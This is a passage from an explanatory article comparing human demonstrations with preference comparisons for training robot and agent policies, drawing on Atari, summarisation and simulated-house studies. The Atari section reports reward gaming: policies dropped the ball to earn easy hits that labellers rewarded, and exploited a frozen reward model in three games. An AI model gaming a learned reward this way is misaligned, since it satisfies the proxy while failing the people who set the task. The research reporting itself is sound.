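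A different penalty could penalise rare behaviour more heavily. Cohen and colleagues reject total variation distance, which limits how much probability a policy can shift but not which actions it shifts it to. That measure would fail even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the χ² divergence, which equals 1/p − 1 for a policy that always does something to which the clone gives probability p. The penalty for throwing the cap would then be 999 instead of 6.9, but it would be just as large for a harmless new grip that the demonstrators happened not to use.

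Cohen and colleagues propose changing the clone so that it asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions the demonstrator might take. In theory this closes the gap, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

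## Comparisons and demonstrations measured against each other

Engineers can train a robot hand to uncap a pen as a person would by paying people to compare videos of the robot, or by paying someone to uncap pens while wearing a tracking glove. The better choice depends on what each kind of data costs, how much the robot can learn from it, and whether the aim is to match what people do or to produce what they like.

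### What each kind of data costs

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues compare the costs for robot hands. They include a third option, learning from ordinary online videos of people.

| | Preference comparisons | Demonstrations | Online videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collect the behaviour | Medium | Large | About zero |
| Human time per item | 10–20 seconds | Minutes | 10–20 seconds |
| Amount of data | Large | Small | Very large |
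| Needs an expert | No | Yes | No |
| Engineering difficulty | Low | High | High |
| Needs conversion from human to robot body | No | Yes | Yes |

The researchers say they have not rigorously quantified these entries, and they did not train a policy on demonstrations to compare with their own. The table is best read as their reasons for choosing comparisons over demonstrations.

Their labelling took only 11 to 22 hours, for four rounds of 1,000 comparisons at 10 to 20 seconds each. But if a demonstration took two minutes, people could record 330 to 670 demonstrations in the same time, or about 20 to 40 for each of the 17 tasks. The hammering arm described earlier learned its swing from five short clips.

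Producing the videos takes much more work than labelling them. Before the first comparison, the researchers had to train 200 policies and record about 12,300 runs, although 1,000 comparisons can use at most 2,000 of them. Someone also had to write a working task reward for every task. Preparing the videos requires expertise that labelling them does not. The extra work matters less to a team that would have trained the policies anyway.

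How hard demonstrations are to collect depends mostly on how closely the robot's body resembles a person's. An ordinary car can record its driver, and 30 minutes of these recordings were enough to change how simulated cars drove. Demonstrating a task for a robot hand with 20 driven joints requires a glove, a trained operator and software to convert the operator's movements into the hand's.

### What one answer conveys

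A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per person per hour. The paper assumes 750 answers an hour and reports that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. An answer carries at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 bits at 10%, so these figures give a maximum of 400 to 540 bits an hour, similar to the paper's estimate.

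A demonstration contains far more data than a comparison. A ten-second demonstration of the pen task would specify 52 numbers 30 times a second, or 15,600 in all. Most can be predicted from earlier ones, and many reflect habit or accident more than anything the demonstrator cares about. Still, a demonstration directly shows how to curl the fingers round the barrel, whereas comparisons can reinforce a curled grip only after the policy has produced one.

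People can compare behaviours that nobody could demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues' labellers could not have steered a simulated robot through a backflip, but they could tell which attempt looked better. A policy trained on comparisons can keep improving as long as people can tell which attempt is better, while a policy that only imitates is unlikely to do much better than its demonstrator.

### Matching people and maximising a score

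Comparisons and demonstrations also affect variety differently. Suppose people uncap pens with three grips, in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and a reward model scores the grips at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With scores this close, a labeller would choose the first grip over the second only 52% of the time.

Behaviour cloning has the lowest expected loss when the policy uses each grip as often as people do, so a perfect clone keeps all three grips. Training on the score maximises the expected score, which rises whenever probability moves from a lower-scoring grip to a higher-scoring one, however small the difference. The best policy therefore always uses the first grip, which scores highest. A KL penalty of strength β for departing from the clone gives results between these extremes.

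| Policy | First grip | Second grip | Third grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect clone | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Score with penalty, β = 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Score with penalty, β = 0.05 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Score without penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary comparisons can't correct a loss of variety, because variety shows only across many runs and a labeller sees two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues say one reason for their KL penalty is to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". Yet when they evaluated their models, they always took the most probable next token, because this scored better than sampling at random. People who judge one summary at a time have no reason to reward a model for being able to write others.

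Variety is worth keeping in some applications but not in others. A simulator full of identical careful drivers would be a poor test for an autonomous car, but a robot that uncaps pens can do it in the same natural way every time. A policy cloned from demonstrations also reproduces people's mistakes about as often as people make them, which Stiennon and colleagues count among the faults of training on human-written text.

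### Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early test of comparisons and demonstrations together. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on a reward model while continuing to imitate them. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program made these comparisons using the game's true score, which the policy did not receive.

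For eight of the games, the table gives scores with all 6,800 comparisons. For the last column, the reward model also learned from pairs in which a program ranked a clip of the expert above an early clip of the policy.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
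| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where random exploration rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone achieved nothing because all the early clips were about equally bad. In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert was mediocre and the policy had to keep imitating a player it could already outperform.

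With only about 1,000 comparisons added to the demonstrations, the combined method also beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Private Eye was an exception, where comparisons made the imitating policy much worse unless the reward model was also trained on the automatic pairs.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Recording the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game, assuming 15 steps a second, while a full set of comparisons took nine hours. In Q*bert, 84 minutes of demonstrations and about 90 minutes of labelling did better than nine hours of labelling alone.

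These results measure the game's score, and nobody judged whether the play looked human. When contractors replaced the program, scores were about the same in most games but clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors preferred clips in which the player hit the ball to clips in which it scored, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised every death, and the policy became passive.

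Demonstrations did not remove the need for fresh comparisons either. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it, the policy learned to exploit it in three games. They saw no lasting exploitation while people (or the program) kept supplying comparisons.

### Summaries

Stiennon and colleagues first trained language models on demonstrations, which were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a set of about 123,000. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used its score to train the summarising model further, with a KL penalty for diverging from the first-stage model.

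Labellers preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only on the human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the gain from preference training came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the larger preference-trained model's lead, at 6.7 billion parameters, over training on summaries alone.

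This does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries is more useful than an hour spent writing them. The written summaries cost the researchers nothing and varied in quality, while the comparisons took thousands of hours from labellers the researchers trained and supervised. A fair test would have paid the same people to write summaries for the same number of hours. According to an appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, this would have been "prohibitively expensive". The researchers argue that comparisons are better for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

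### Agents in a simulated house

Side-by-side comparison works for summaries because two models can summarise the same post, but it works badly when two recordings have little in common. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, faced this problem with an agent in a simulated house. A person typed requests for five minutes ("Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub") while the agent tried to carry them out. Two such sessions could differ in the rooms, the objects and every request.

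The researchers therefore had people compare moments within one session. A rater watched the recording from the agent's point of view and clicked to mark clear progress or a clear mistake, on average 14 times in five minutes. A progress mark between two moments counted as a preference for the later one, and a mistake mark as a preference for the earlier one. The reward model learned a value U for each moment from these preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers excluded pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

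The reward for each step is the change in U. If picking up the tissue roll raises U from 0.2 to 1.0 and dropping it lowers U to 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.8 and then -0.5. Over a session, the rewards add up to the final U minus the starting U. Adding a constant to every U changes no reward, and the agent gains nothing just by making the session longer, which avoids one weakness of summed scores.

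Training began with behaviour cloning on recordings of two people, one giving instructions and the other following them. Reinforcement learning then maximised the learned reward, but the cloning loss stayed in the objective, so the demonstrations continued to restrain the policy. During reinforcement learning, the program replayed a recorded person's instructions, so that person could not react to what the agent did.

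People who gave the finished agent new requests judged it successful 89% of the time, about 92% or 93% of the success rate for human players in the same role. The same people rated the agent trained by cloning alone significantly lower. In an automatic test of putting one object next to another, performance from cloning had stopped improving, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent with reinforcement learning also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions.

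Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions. At five minutes each, the sessions amount to about 30,000 hours of video, although raters could skip through it. Abramson and colleagues did not test what the same effort would have achieved if put into more demonstrations. They also measured whether the agent did what the person asked, and an agent could do well on this measure while moving in a way no person would.

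### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

All three projects started with a policy trained on demonstrations and refined it with human judgements. The method is still in use. DeepSeek trained R1 on written examples before applying preference rewards, and Lin and colleagues trained a peeling robot on demonstrations before an expert rated its strokes.

The order makes sense because comparisons are informative only if some of the behaviour is worth choosing. Ding and colleagues, for example, dropped three tasks that their policies had too much difficulty completing. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which describes the cloned agent that Abramson and colleagues started from, adds that people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows basic competence.

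For a policy that also has a task reward, the full recipe would be to clone the demonstrations, keep the clone as an anchor policy, and maximise

task reward + α × learned score − β × KL(policy, anchor)

The task reward corrects the clone's failures, the learned score corrects habits that people dislike, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit either of them. None of the studies in this section trained a policy with all three terms.

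#### Choosing questions after a demonstration

Demonstrations can also help to decide which comparisons to ask for. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) do this with Bayes' rule in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a robot arm's distance from its goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The weights are unknown, so the program keeps a probability for each possible set.

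The program first updates these probabilities from a demonstration. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by e^(βR), where R is the demonstration's total reward under those weights and β here measures how far to trust the demonstrator. Suppose a person is equally likely to care mostly about finger position or mostly about speed, and the demonstration earns 60 under the first possibility and 10 under the second. A β of 0.02, the researchers' usual setting, multiplies the odds of finger position by e^(0.02 × 50) = 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A β of 1 would raise it to almost 100%, even if the demonstration was clumsy.

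The program then asks for comparisons. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain,

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

with uncertainty measured as entropy. An earlier example had three reward models that put the chance of a labeller choosing the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If each model is equally likely to be right, the gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. For a pair where all three say 0.5, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The formula therefore favours questions that the program can't predict but the person can answer easily. Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older rule, called volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. People found the new questions significantly easier.

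In the pen example, suppose people who care about finger position would choose a slow, natural run over a fast, crossed one 95% of the time, and people who care about speed would do so 5% of the time. If the person chooses the natural run, the probability that they care about finger position rises from 73% to 98%. The program stops asking when no question offers more information than the threshold the engineer set.

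Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but a program that already has one can choose better questions. The argument is convincing for a single question but less secure for a series, because the program plans only one question ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good result over the whole series.

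In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for a robot arm. For the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and the poor ones misled the program.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers because they worked equally well for a simulated user. Participants thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better and preferred that system. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some robots trained only on demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that they never reached for the goal. But participants did not find comparisons significantly easier, partly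 because the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each question.

This study comes closest to testing comparisons directly against demonstrations, although it did not equalise the time people spent on each. It also depended on someone choosing the right few features beforehand. A neural network that scores finger movement has many thousands of weights to learn, so 15 comparisons would be too few to train it well.

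### When each is the better choice

Demonstrations are the better choice when people can control the same machine as the policy, or when recordings already exist. Driving meets both conditions. Demonstrations also suit projects that must reproduce the full range of human behaviour, such as traffic simulation, and tasks where trial and error never finds a natural solution. They are a poor choice when the demonstrators are unskilled or the controls are awkward.

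Comparisons are better than demonstrations when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, because the robot's body is too unlike theirs or the task is too hard. They are also better when people want something different from what they do. For example, recordings of the drivers Basu and colleagues studied would not have revealed what those drivers wanted. But comparisons require a policy that already behaves acceptably some of the time, and labellers who broadly agree on what they are looking for. Labellers did not always agree when judging smooth movement.

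Demonstrations and comparisons are both useful for training a robot hand to uncap pens. A few glove recordings could supply the curled grip that ten training runs might never produce. Converting the recordings to the robot's joints would probably leave some fingers at odd angles, and labellers could then choose the versions that look right. If the glove recordings turned out badly, the robot-arm results suggest using only the best one and spending the remaining time on comparisons.
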